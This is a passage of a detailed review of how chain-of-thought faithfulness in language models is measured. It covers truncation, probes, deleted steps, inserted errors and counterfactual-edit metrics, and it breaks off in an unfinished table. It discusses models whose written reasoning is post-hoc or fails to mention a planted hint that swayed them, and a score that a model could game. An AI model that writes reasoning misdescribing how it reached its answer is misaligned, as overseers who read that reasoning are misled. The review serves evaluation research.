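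So a good part of the correlation probably follows from the definition, given that reasoning made little difference on these benchmarks. The appendix gives N only as a plot, so we can't calculate the exact share from its tables. The same-answer rate does still differ from accuracy. On LogiQA, Llama 2 gave the same answer 51% to 59% of the time but was right only 33% to 40% of the time. It was repeating its mistakes, often even when the options changed order.

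### Is it accuracy in disguise, or do able models need their reasoning less?

The title of the 2024 paper suggests that the measure reflects accuracy, not how a model uses its CoT. If that is right, two tasks on which a model is equally accurate should give about the same score, however much the CoT contributed. Lanham and colleagues had offered another explanation, that more capable models actually need their reasoning less. In that case, the same-answer rate should depend on what a model can do without a CoT, and it should stay low wherever the model needs the CoT to reach its answer.

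Two benchmarks from the replication help distinguish these explanations. With the options reordered, Llama 2's accuracy with a CoT rose by about 14 points between the 7-billion and 70-billion models on both AQuA and MMLU, while the same-answer rate rose by less than 3 points. The larger model was more accurate there mainly because reasoning helped it more, and the measure did not count this gain as a loss of faithfulness.

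Newer models show the difference more clearly. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. On a set of commonsense questions, it got 85% right without a CoT and 84% with one, so it must have given the same, correct answer both times on at least 69% of them. On the analytical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, it got 32% right without a CoT and 89% with one. At least 57% of its answers must have changed, which leaves a same-answer rate of 43% at most. Its final accuracy was about the same on both tasks, so final accuracy cannot explain the large gap between its same-answer rates.

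The answer the model gives without reasoning is still a weak point in this comparison. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a CoT changed the answer in 65% of cases for distilled models, which are trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models such as Qwen3-32B. They concluded that distilled models rely heavily on their CoT. But many of the distilled models' answers without a CoT were close to guesses. Without a CoT, the 32-billion-parameter distilled version of Qwen got 19% of the five-option commonsense questions right, compared with 20% for random guessing and 87% for an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size.

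The distilled model is unlikely to have lacked the knowledge, since it answered 86% of the law school test's reading comprehension questions correctly without any reasoning. Its training may have accustomed it to writing first, so that it could not answer some kinds of question immediately. If so, it had to write something before answering, but the 65% does not show that it needed the particular reasoning it wrote. If a model guesses among five options without a CoT, its answer will differ from the one it gives with a CoT about 80% of the time, whether the reasoning derives the answer or merely precedes it.

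Resck and colleagues avoided this problem by damaging the reasoning instead of removing it, and they varied the language instead of comparing different models. They gave four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters the same questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, which has far less training text. A model that knows a medical fact in English may fail to recall it in Yoruba. On knowledge questions, changing one word in the CoT to its opposite noticeably lowered the probability of the original answer in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba cases. On mathematics and logic questions, where the model has to work out the answer in any language, the average effect was about the same across languages.

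The models were also less sure of their answers in languages with less training text, which could explain the trend because answers with small margins are easier to change. But their confidence fell by similar amounts on both kinds of question, so indecisiveness alone should have produced the same pattern in both. Accuracy is harder to rule out as a cause. When Resck and colleagues kept only correct answers, the trend on knowledge questions halved and was no longer statistically significant, although it still differed significantly from the trend on reasoning questions. They also discarded most of the Yoruba data because the models produced a usable CoT and answer for only 35% of the questions. On balance, the results support the idea that models rely more on their reasoning when they cannot recall the answer, though the effect is probably smaller than the difference between 4% and 35% suggests.

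*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. A model with limited computation gains little by deriving from scratch an answer it is already confident in. Training should then favour models that reason less when they are confident and discount reasoning that contradicts a confident answer.

If a model's reliance on its CoT depends on how much it needs it, "larger models reason less faithfully" is too broad a conclusion. A larger model needs its CoT less on questions it can answer without reasoning. On questions that no model can answer that way, larger models may rely on their CoT more. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) found this for a puzzle about tracking objects through a series of swaps.

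### Unneeded reasoning can still be accurate

Even if the measure worked perfectly, it would show only that a model did not need its CoT. The CoT could still be accurate, as when a model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 internally and then writes out the same multiplication.

Suppose another model has seen the Huhulian question in training and simply remembers that the answer is 7.2%. If it also writes out the multiplication, that text misdescribes how the model got its answer. Yet both models have a same-answer rate of 100%, so no normalisation of that rate can distinguish them.

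The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* uses a causal diagram to explain the distinction. Researchers usually test whether the question leads to the CoT and the CoT leads to the answer. On an easy question, an earlier computation inside the model may instead produce both the CoT and the answer, so that both reflect that computation.

Lanham and colleagues wrote only that there is "no strong reason to believe" that reasoning produced after the answer is faithful, which is weaker than saying there is reason to believe it is unfaithful. This distinction is easy to miss when a same-answer rate is labelled "unfaithfulness", as it is in the 2024 formulas. Bentham and colleagues pointed out that the reasoning of highly capable models usually looks sensible to people. If higher accuracy meant less faithful reasoning, as the stronger interpretation implies, these models would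 have to be thinking in some quite different way whenever they solved a task well. That is possible, but a changed-answer rate is far from sufficient evidence for it. In their conference slides, Bentham and colleagues asked whether larger models really are less faithful or whether existing methods fail to detect their faithfulness.

The results for model size differ when a test checks what the reasoning mentions. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often twelve reasoning models acknowledged a planted hint that had influenced them, with another model judging whether they had acknowledged it. The number of parameters active at a time explained only 7% of the variation between models. Two models of 32 billion parameters acknowledged the hint at rates of 56% and 81%.

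Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models. They planted a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and tracked the probability of the cued answer as the CoT progressed. In two of the distilled models, the probability often rose gradually during the CoT, which never mentioned the cue. In the reasoning models, the probability was usually high before the CoT began and barely changed, even when the CoT cited the cue as the reason for the answer. Comparing answers with and without reasoning would therefore favour the distilled models, although a reader could learn the real reason for the answer only from the reasoning models' CoTs.

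## What do truncation and inserted errors show when a model is weak or strong?

In a truncation test, the tester asks the model for an answer at several points in its reasoning, which gives more evidence than a single comparison with and without a CoT. But the tester can't see where the early answers come from, which is also the main weakness of the no-CoT answer.

Suppose a tester cuts the Huhulian chain after its first sentence, which only restates that 30% of Huhulians own a television, and the model answers (D), 7.2%. The model may have worked this out before writing anything, it may have guessed, or it may choose (D) whenever it has no better basis for an answer. The interruption itself can also affect the answer. Models learn to answer after they have finished reasoning, so they would rarely produce a chain that stops after one sentence and jumps to "The answer is". Researchers call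 such text off-policy, and a model's response to it may not reflect what the model has worked out so far.

| Source of the early answer | Usual effect on the truncation score | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model already knew it | Low, because early and final answers match | Look for the answer in the model's internal activations |
| A guess | High, because guesses rarely match the final answer | Ask again from the same cut |
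| A default letter | High if the finished reasoning overrides the default, low if it doesn't | Shuffle the options |
| A reaction to the odd cut text | Often high, but hard to predict | Ask for the answer in a different way |

The usual interpretation of a low score, that the missing steps made no difference, is safe only if the model already knew the answer. High scores are ambiguous too. A model that guesses among five options at every cut, and then gives the answer stated in its finished chain, gets an AOC of 0.70 on a four-sentence chain, whether the last sentence completes a calculation or states a randomly chosen letter.

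Default answers may explain some of the results for the distilled models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the three distilled models got 47% or 48% right before reasoning, which is no better than chance, while the two reasoning models got 71% and 73%. Yet the distilled models were surer of their first answers. The entropy of those answers averaged 0.46, compared with 0.72 for the reasoning models, on a scale where 0 means certainty and even guessing would give close to 1. If all three distilled models leaned towards the same word, that would produce both the low entropy and the nearly identical accuracies. A count of each model's yes and no answers would show whether they did.

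Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of the CoT. In the distilled models, it often jumped near the end, frequently at the last step. They took this as a sign that the model needed the whole chain, and they may be right. But the last step usually states the answer, so a model that gives a default answer whenever a tester interrupts it would show the same jump.

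### Comparing early answers with hidden states

One way to check whether a model had settled on an answer before it finished reasoning is to examine its internal activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished CoT. The first was truncation, in which they cut off the model's thinking and began its reply so that the next token had to be a letter. The second was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's activations without interrupting it. In the third, another language model read the text so far and named the answer the first model had settled on, if any. The researchers called the reasoning performative when the first two methods could predict the answer well before the reader could find it in the text.

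They ran this comparison on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved together. They quantified this by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improved over the CoT. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between datasets was smaller for GPT-OSS, where the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

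One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave over 90% probability to choice (B) before DeepSeek-R1 started writing. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's prediction. In another example, about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. Its prediction switched at about the point where the model wrote in its CoT that the question was about Python 3.

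For these large models, forced answers mean roughly what truncation tests assume, since a probe that doesn't interrupt the model gives similar results. The results for smaller models are harder to interpret. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At the start of the CoT, a probe predicted the final answer better for larger models, although the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models differed little. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the CoT. They concluded that smaller models have more left to work out when they start writing, and so reason less performatively.

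In the two smallest models, the forced answers were less accurate than the probe throughout the CoT. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, they matched the final answer less often in the second half of the CoT than in the first, even as the probe improved. A model should be better at naming its eventual answer when it has more of its own reasoning in context. Boppana and colleagues suggested that the interruption produces off-policy text, and that the larger distilled models may rely too heavily on whatever calculation is interrupted. A truncation test would count every mismatch between the forced and final answers as dependence on the missing steps.

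They left GPQA-Diamond out of the size comparison because it was too hard for the smaller models, which defaulted to particular answer choices. This was sensible, since those defaults would have made the early answers meaningless. But the comparison therefore covers only the benchmark on which large models need little reasoning.

Indecision can also look like dependence on the CoT in probe results. A probe predicts the model's final answer. If Model Y answers 7.2% in 60% of its runs and 24% in the rest, no probe that reads its activations before the CoT can be right more than 60% of the time. Averaged over the whole CoT, the best probe was right 55% of the time for the smallest distilled model, 73% for the largest, and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. Some of that difference may come from randomness in the final answers. Sampling several chains for each question would show how predictable each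 model's answer was.

### Models can abandon an answer they already had

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes a similar experiment on five ordinary instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its probes used the activations at the last token before the CoT, and every question had two possible answers. The paper reports the probes' AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model on two tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging whether social behaviour was acceptable. It was between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where a CoT raised the largest model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

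The same paper tests what happens when the CoT is missing or wrong, using 50 questions per task that each model had answered correctly. Replacing the CoT with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with an incorrect CoT changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in all five models, even though a CoT helped least on that task and the probes could predict the answer almost perfectly beforehand. The models had an answer before they wrote anything, but changed it when given a CoT for the other one.

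If a model switches its answer after a tester inserts an error into its reasoning, then reasoning of that kind can override the model's first answer. The switch doesn't show that the original reasoning influenced that first answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it. This is a problem for the standard reading of inserted errors, which treats the switch as evidence of such influence.

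The paper also tests whether the probes had found something that affects the answer. Adding the probe's direction to the activations while a model wrote its response changed answers more often than adding an equally large, unrelated direction. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify its new answer. The unrelated directions also changed answers, at a rate that levelled off at around 50%, as expected if the model ends up guessing between two options. They had less effect on the larger models, which is the main reason the probe direction stood out more in those models. So comparing models by raw flip rates can mislead even when the tester edits activations instead of text.

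The steering evidence has limits. Steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have affected that answer directly. In the one reasoning model the paper examines, neither kind of steering changed many answers, although a probe could still partly predict them.

### Removing one step at a time

A tester can also delete one step of a chain and keep the rest. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran this test on 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They used "necessity" to mean the share of deletions that changed the answer, and interpreted low necessity as a sign that the reasoning was decorative. Most of the models failed by this measure. Deleting a step changed the answer 1.7% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 answered medical questions, and 0.1% of the time when GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive. OpenAI's o4-mini, by contrast, had a necessity of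 between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks.

A more ordinary explanation for low necessity is that the steps of a good argument overlap. If a tester deletes the sentence in the Huhulian chain that gives 24% as the share of owners with four sets, the multiplication still contains the number. If the tester deletes the multiplication, the model can redo it from the two percentages. No single deletion changes the answer, even for a model that could never have found 7.2% without writing out its steps. One tested model, Kimi-K2.5, got 2% of a set of school maths problems right without a CoT and 96% with one, but its necessity was only 1.4%. Basu and Chakraborty concluded that its steps were interchangeable scaffolding, but the model could equally well have been reconstructing each deleted step from those around it.

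Basu and Chakraborty anticipated an objection along these lines, but their rebuttal reverses an inequality. They argued that if a chain contains k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step can damage at most one of them, so necessity can't exceed 1/k. They concluded that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But the bound implies that k is *at most* 1,000, and two routes satisfy that. Two complete and separate routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero.

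The high necessity scores are also doubtful. The paper's table for the four tasks other than reviews and maths lists 17 combinations of model and task. The eight with a necessity below 10% all have an accuracy above 81%, and the nine with a necessity of 39% or more all have an accuracy below 81%. The most extreme case is Nemotron-Ultra on the medical questions, with a necessity of 73% and an accuracy of 26%. A model that is mostly guessing would change its answer after almost any deletion. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the high scores, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a necessity of 54% on maths problems while getting 92% right.

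Errors in extracting a model's answers can produce the same pattern. When Claude Opus sorted news stories by topic, the extraction software at first picked up category names that the model had mentioned only in passing. Fixing this raised the model's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and cut its measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Anyone relying on the uncorrected figures would have classed its reasoning as genuine.

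A similar problem may affect o4-mini, the model with the best overall score. When Basu and Chakraborty showed it a review and a single step of its reasoning, it matched its original verdict 1.6% of the time. There are only two verdicts, so random guessing would match about half the time. Deleting a step changed its verdict in 88% of cases, also far more than guessing would. Most likely, many of its replies contained no readable verdict, and the scoring counted them as changed answers.

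### Ignoring, correcting and following an error

A model can follow an inserted error, or recover from it either silently or openly. Suppose the inserted error is that 24% of all Huhulians have at least four television sets. A model that recovers openly might write, "Wait, the 24% only applies to people who own a television", and then multiply to get 7.2%. Someone reading the finished chain could see how the model got its answer, because it rejected the error for a stated reason and showed its calculation. Yet by the standard reading, the model ignored its reasoning, since its answer didn't change. A tester who counts only changed answers can't tell this apart from silent recovery.

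Following an inserted error is just as ambiguous. The model may be relying on what it has written, or it may be unable to tell that the step is false. Models differ greatly in their ability to spot errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports results from a benchmark that asks for the location of the first mistake in a chain. The reasoning model QwQ-32B found 90% of the mistakes in multistep arithmetic, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4, but only 53% in a word-sorting task. Two models could therefore rely on their reasoning to the same degree and still have very different flip rates, because only one of them can spot the inserted error.

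Jia and Mu ran one of the largest experiments that separates the three responses. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a mix of difficult reasoning tasks). They kept the questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. Then they altered one step, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, and made the model continue from there. They did not ask for the answer in a separate turn, because the model could then have solved the question from scratch.

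For GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. For the other two benchmarks, they used five kinds of text edit, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one or contradicting a premise. This gave them 21,238 continuations with a usable label.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before the edit (%) | Followed the error (%) | Recovered openly (%) | Recovered silently (%) |
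|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 94.5 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 36.3 | 41.5 |
| BBH | 57.9 | 40.9 | 21.7 | 37.4 |

The model follows more of the errors as its accuracy falls. Jia and Mu concluded that a CoT is decorative on easy tasks and starts to constrain the answer as a model nears the limit of its competence. They also saw a dilemma for overseeing models by reading their reasoning. On easy tasks the text doesn't determine the answer, and on hard tasks the model may follow an error to its conclusion before anyone can step in.

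### Hard tasks or damaging edits?

The first row of the table differs from the others in both difficulty and kind of edit. To separate the two, Jia and Mu tried text edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on some harder tasks, including BBH's multistep arithmetic problems.

| Followed the error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical edit | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text edit | 6.5% | 18.6% |

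Both kinds of edit had more effect on the harder task, so difficulty matters. In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for only 0.8%, but these figures overstate the importance of difficulty relative to edit type. On multistep arithmetic, numerical edits misled the model 46 percentage points more often than text edits, presumably because a wrong number corrupts the calculation itself. The regression could not detect that difference within its hardest category, which contained only numerical edits. On two other computational tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, numerical edits misled the model slightly less often than text edits.

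The size of the numerical error hardly mattered. Adding one to a number in the multistep arithmetic misled the model 68.1% of the time, and doubling the number and adding three misled it 64.5% of the time. If the model was failing to notice errors, making them larger barely helped it notice them.

MMLU gives cleaner evidence, as Jia and Mu say, because all its subjects share the same format and the same five edits. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where it had answered 93% of the questions correctly, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it had answered 36% correctly.

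### What the correct-answer filter leaves uncontrolled

Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so a wrong answer afterward is a change. The model may still have answered some of them correctly by luck, without knowing the answer.

Suppose a model knows the answers to some four-option questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If it gets 93% right, about 2.5% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. If it gets 36% right, about 59% were. Now suppose any edit, however harmless, makes it guess again wherever it guessed before. Three quarters of those new guesses will be wrong. Even if the model never followed an inserted error, its answer would become wrong on 2% of the questions it first got right in the easier subject and on 44% of those in the harder one. Jia and Mu observed rates of 7.5% in psychology and 52.2% in college mathematics.

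The real effect of luck is probably smaller, because Gemma continued from a chain that had already led to the right answer once, which would often lead it back to that answer, and because Jia and Mu used greedy decoding, so the model wasn't sampling at random. But small margins alone could produce a steep rise in error-following as accuracy falls. Jia and Mu acknowledged that the filter tends to select questions near the limit of the model's competence, and argued that this biases every difficulty level in the same direction. It does, but the size of the bias differs greatly between levels. Every continuation in their analysis followed a damaged step, so there are none from the same points with a harmless step to compare them with.

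They do offer some evidence that the model took up the errors. They measured what share of the tokens introduced by the edit reappeared in the continuation. On MMLU, 3.8% reappeared in continuations that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 1.9% in silent recoveries, and the other two benchmarks showed differences in the same direction. So the wrong answers weren't all coincidences, but the overlap is too small to show which ones were. Counting only answers that match the edit, as Xin did with object-tracking puzzles, would exclude some of the cases where the model first guessed right by luck and then guessed wrong.

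The filter also leaves out every question the model first got wrong. Those are the cases where someone overseeing a model would most want to know whether a mistake in the written reasoning led to the wrong answer.

### Telling silent from open recovery

Jia and Mu used a language model as a judge to sort the recoveries into silent and open ones. They then gave the judge the same 15,336 recovered continuations with four differently worded sets of instructions. The share it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

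Much of this depends on one kind of case, in which the model continues with the correct value but never mentions the error. In one example, a step is edited so that "not(True)" evaluates to True, and the model continues with False. It may have noticed the error and corrected it without saying so, or it may never have taken the edited step into account. Under the instructions used for the main results, this counted as a correction. Two human annotators, who independently labelled 500 continuations, counted it as silent. They agreed on 97.4% of the labels, but they reclassified 86 of the 119 continuations that the main labels had recorded as corrections. The 36.3% figure for open recovery on MMLU is therefore probably much too high.

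The instructions did not affect the share of followed errors, because the judge relabelled only the recoveries. However, the annotators found that the software had misread correct answers given as words or option letters. In a small random sample, error-following on BBH was 44% under the original scoring and 24% according to the annotators. The annotators' figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the three benchmarks stay in the same order, but the gap between MMLU and BBH is much smaller.

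### Does the pattern hold in other models?

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was weaker than Gemma on all three benchmarks and followed more of the errors (12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH). This is consistent with a model relying more on its CoT when the task is hard for it, but also with smaller margins and a poorer ability to detect errors. Jia and Mu had to set aside the Llama results for wrong-answer assertions inserted into GSM8K chains, because in 97.7% of those cases Llama treated the assertion as the final answer and stopped.

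A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters is an exception to this pattern. Its accuracy on GSM8K was only 38.5%, lower than Llama's, yet it followed just 5.1% of the inserted errors there and 2.7% on MMLU. Jia and Mu attributed this to a habit of checking acquired from training on reasoning. But the model thinks at length before it writes up a solution, and they edited the write-up. A simpler explanation may be that the earlier thinking was still in its context, with the correct answer above the inserted error.

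### Larger reasoning models mostly recover

Von Recum and colleagues edited the chains of thought of nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine models had solved, and applied seven edits at five points in each chain. Three edits were adversarial: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. The others included random characters, a passage from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of the chain so far. The model then continued each edited chain eight times, and the researchers counted the model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

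Most of the models recovered almost every time, and the smallest one did worst. After five wrong steps, with some of the model's own reasoning between them, the two strongest models were still right more than 99% of the time. These scores somewhat overstate robustness, because a model can follow the error in three of eight runs and still count as robust. Even so, they are far from the 41% rate of error-following that Jia and Mu reported for Gemma on BBH.

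The edits changed how the strongest models reasoned, even though their answers stayed the same. This suggests that the models were using their reasoning, although by the standard reading, unchanged answers mean they hardly used it. In unedited chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. This share rose sharply after most of the edits, then returned to normal within about five sentences. One model, given a passage about the American Civil War in the middle of a problem about two-digit numbers, wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem. Inserting a wrong step also lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models, and in each of them the increase was larger than after a correct step written by another model.

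Von Recum and colleagues concluded that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery. They tested this by adding the word "Wait" right after the edit in the logic problems. When the edit was an unrelated chain of thought inserted early, adding "Wait" raised the share of robust results by 20.5 percentage points. When the edit was a wrong step, the gain was less than one point at every position. Doubt may help a model return to its topic, but this experiment gives little evidence that it helps the model find a mistake.

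Paraphrasing did more consistent damage than any of the adversarial edits. The paraphrases removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, in several cases writing chains about 60% shorter than the originals. Paraphrasing also changed more text than the other edits, since it rewrote everything up to the cut instead of a single step. Even so, subtracting the effect of a paraphrase from that of an inserted error could give one of these models a negative dependence score.

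In a final experiment, they let one model continue from another model's damaged chain, with the edit about 30% of the way through.

| Model that continued the chain | Chain by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Chain by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Chain by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

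The percentages are the shares of problems with at least five correct answers out of eight, and they depend almost entirely on which model continues the reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gains about two points from starting with QwQ-32B's reasoning instead of its own. This suggests that tests with inserted errors mostly measure whether the model can solve the rest of the problem. If they mainly measured how closely a model follows the text in front of it, a better text should have helped more. Some of the smallest model's failures may not be due to the edit, since a problem qualified if the model had solved it just once, and the model might not have solved it five times out of eight with its reasoning unedited.

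## How do chance flips distort tests of what an explanation mentions?

Some tests edit the question instead of the reasoning, then check whether the explanation mentions the edit. Suppose a tester inserts the word "wealthy" before "Huhulians". Model Y, which answers 7.2% on 60% of its runs and 24% on the rest, happens to answer 7.2% before the edit and 24% after it. Its explanation works through the percentages and never mentions wealth. If the word didn't cause the change, the explanation correctly omits it, but the test still counts the explanation as unfaithful.

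In tests of what an explanation mentions, chance flips usually make an indecisive model's explanations look less faithful, whereas in tests that edit the model's reasoning, they mostly make the model look more dependent on that reasoning.

### The counterfactual test

Atanasova and colleagues called their version the counterfactual test (CT) and ran it on small models trained to give both an answer and an explanation. In one example, a model judged whether a text about a musician in a black suit supported the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the text neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. When the sentence said "blue suit" instead, the model switched to "contradiction" and explained that a man is not a tall person. The test's verdict that this explanation is unfaithful is convincing here, because the suit's color is an obvious reason for the new answer and the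 explanation doesn't mention it.

For each question, the test tried four candidate insertions at each of four positions, and counted the question against the model if any insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. The more insertions are tried, the more likely it is that at least one will flip the answer by chance. If each of the 16 insertions had a 5% chance of changing the answer whatever it said, and the attempts were independent, 56% of questions would have at least one flip. At 1%, 15% would. Attempts on the same question aren't independent, since an answer with a large margin will survive all 16, but the search will still find more flips in a model with many small margins.

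Atanasova and colleagues inserted words from two sources, a model they had trained to find words that change the answer and a random selection of adjectives and adverbs. The random words changed the answer on 34% to 52% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. In 10 of 12 comparisons, explanations omitted the random words more often than the trained model's words. The researchers suggested that random words are rare in the datasets, so the explanations rarely use them. The results also fit another possibility, that random words more often flip a nearly tied answer just by disturbing the text, which leaves the explanation with less to report.

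They did consider that an edit might change the answer indirectly, for instance by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. They expected this to be rare and thought the explanation should mention the edit anyway, because the model changed its answer after the edit.

That argument is reasonable if the model would have kept its answer without the edit, but not if rerunning the same question would have changed the answer anyway. The case is harder when a word tips a near tie under greedy decoding. The word did make the difference, so an explanation that omits it is incomplete. But dozens of other words would have done the same, and the more informative explanation, which the test doesn't credit, would be that the two answers were nearly tied.

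### From mentions to correlations

Siegel and colleagues (2025) wrote the CT as a score. For each edit, let I be 1 if the model's top answer changes and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word and 0 otherwise. Then

CT faithfulness = Σ EᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ

The score is the share of answer-changing edits that the explanations mention. Suppose a tester makes 100 edits, and five of them change the answer because of their content. The explanations mention 80% of those five edits and 40% of the other 95. If no other answers change, the score is 4/5, or 0.80. If ten more answers flip by chance, the explanations mention four of those ten edits, and the score falls to 8/15, or 0.53.

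A model can also score well on the CT without saying anything useful, by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues formalised this weakness by calling a metric α-gameable if some model can score at least α on it, given unlimited data, even though its mentions are statistically independent of which edits mattered. They proved that the CT is 1-gameable, meaning that such a model can get a perfect score. The model in their proof guesses every answer at random and copies out the input, so it gets full marks for mentioning the edits even though all of its flips are chance flips.

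The correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which the same group had introduced in 2024, avoids this by also looking at the edits that did not matter:

CCT = correlation between E and the total variation distance

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities. For the "greyish" building described earlier, it is 0.94, and the explanation doesn't mention "greyish", which lowers the score. In another example, the text given to the same model describes a teacher warning her students in a museum. Adding "exultantly" to the claim that she wanted them to enjoy the trip produced a distance of 0.97, and the explanation did mention the added word.

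The CCT requires answer probabilities, which some companies don't provide, so the 2025 paper proposes a simpler version:

phi-CCT = correlation between E and I

If a model's mentions are independent of the edits' effects, it can't score above zero on either correlation, on average and with enough data. (If it mentions every edit, the correlation is undefined because E never varies.) These proofs show that a model can't get a high score without conveying some information about which edits mattered. But a model that conveys this information can still score poorly, because even a perfectly accurate explanation will correlate poorly with the model's flips if half of them are noise.

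Such flips distort the CCT less than the phi-CCT. If an edit moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, the phi-CCT counts it as fully influential, while the CCT records a change of only 0.02. Siegel and colleagues judged such cases rare enough to ignore. Across all their combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the CT explained 9%. This is good evidence that the two correlations usually agree, but weaker evidence that they agree for any one indecisive model, for which near ties may be common. Indecision also still affects the CCT. Because it measures changes in probability and not in log-odds, the edits it scores as most influential will tend to fall on questions where the model was already unsure.

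### The flip rate changes the score

Even if every flip is real, the phi-CCT depends on how many there are. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of answer-changing edits that the explanations mention, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of other edits that they mention. Let k be the number of edits that changed the answer divided by the number that did not. Siegel and colleagues showed that

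phi-CCT = √k (TPR − FPR) / √[(k·TPR + FPR)(k(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

Take a model that always mentions 80% of the edits that changed its answer and 40% of the others.

| Share of edits that change the answer | phi-CCT |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.36 |

The explanations are equally informative in every row, yet the score more than doubles as the flip rate rises from 5% to 50%. A tester comparing two models on the same edits would therefore rate the one whose answers flip more often as more faithful, at least up to a flip rate of about 55%, where the score peaks. The lowest rate in the table, 1.4%, is the measured share of edits that changed the answers of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on ComVE, a dataset in which the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense.

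The formula also gives short explanations higher scores when flips are rare. Suppose that the same model, when told to be concise, mentions 40% of the edits that changed its answer and 10% of the others. At a flip rate of 5%, the concise explanations score 0.20 and the longer ones 0.18. At 50%, the concise explanations score 0.35 and the longer ones 0.41. Siegel and colleagues saw the first pattern in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored higher on both correlations when they asked for concise explanations.

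### What F-AUROC fixes

Siegel and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that labels each edit as influential or not. They ask the model for explanations of several lengths, plot each length as a point with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical, and add the corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). F-AUROC is the area of the smallest convex shape containing these points. It ranges from 0.5, where mentions carry no information, to 1.

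With a single length, this area is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. For the model in the table, it is 0.70 at every flip rate, because the formula no longer includes k. Adding the concise explanations as a second point raises the area to 0.74, so the model gets credit for being able to adjust how much it mentions. Siegel and colleagues proved that F-AUROC, like the correlations, can't be trivially gamed. If mentions are independent of influence, TPR and FPR approach the same value, and the area approaches its minimum of 0.5.

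F-AUROC still uses the flip as its standard of what mattered. If some flips are noise, that standard is wrong, and adjusting for the number of flips won't correct it. The earlier example with 100 edits shows the effect on all three scores.

| | 5 real flips | 15 real flips | 5 real and 10 chance flips |
|---|---|---|---|
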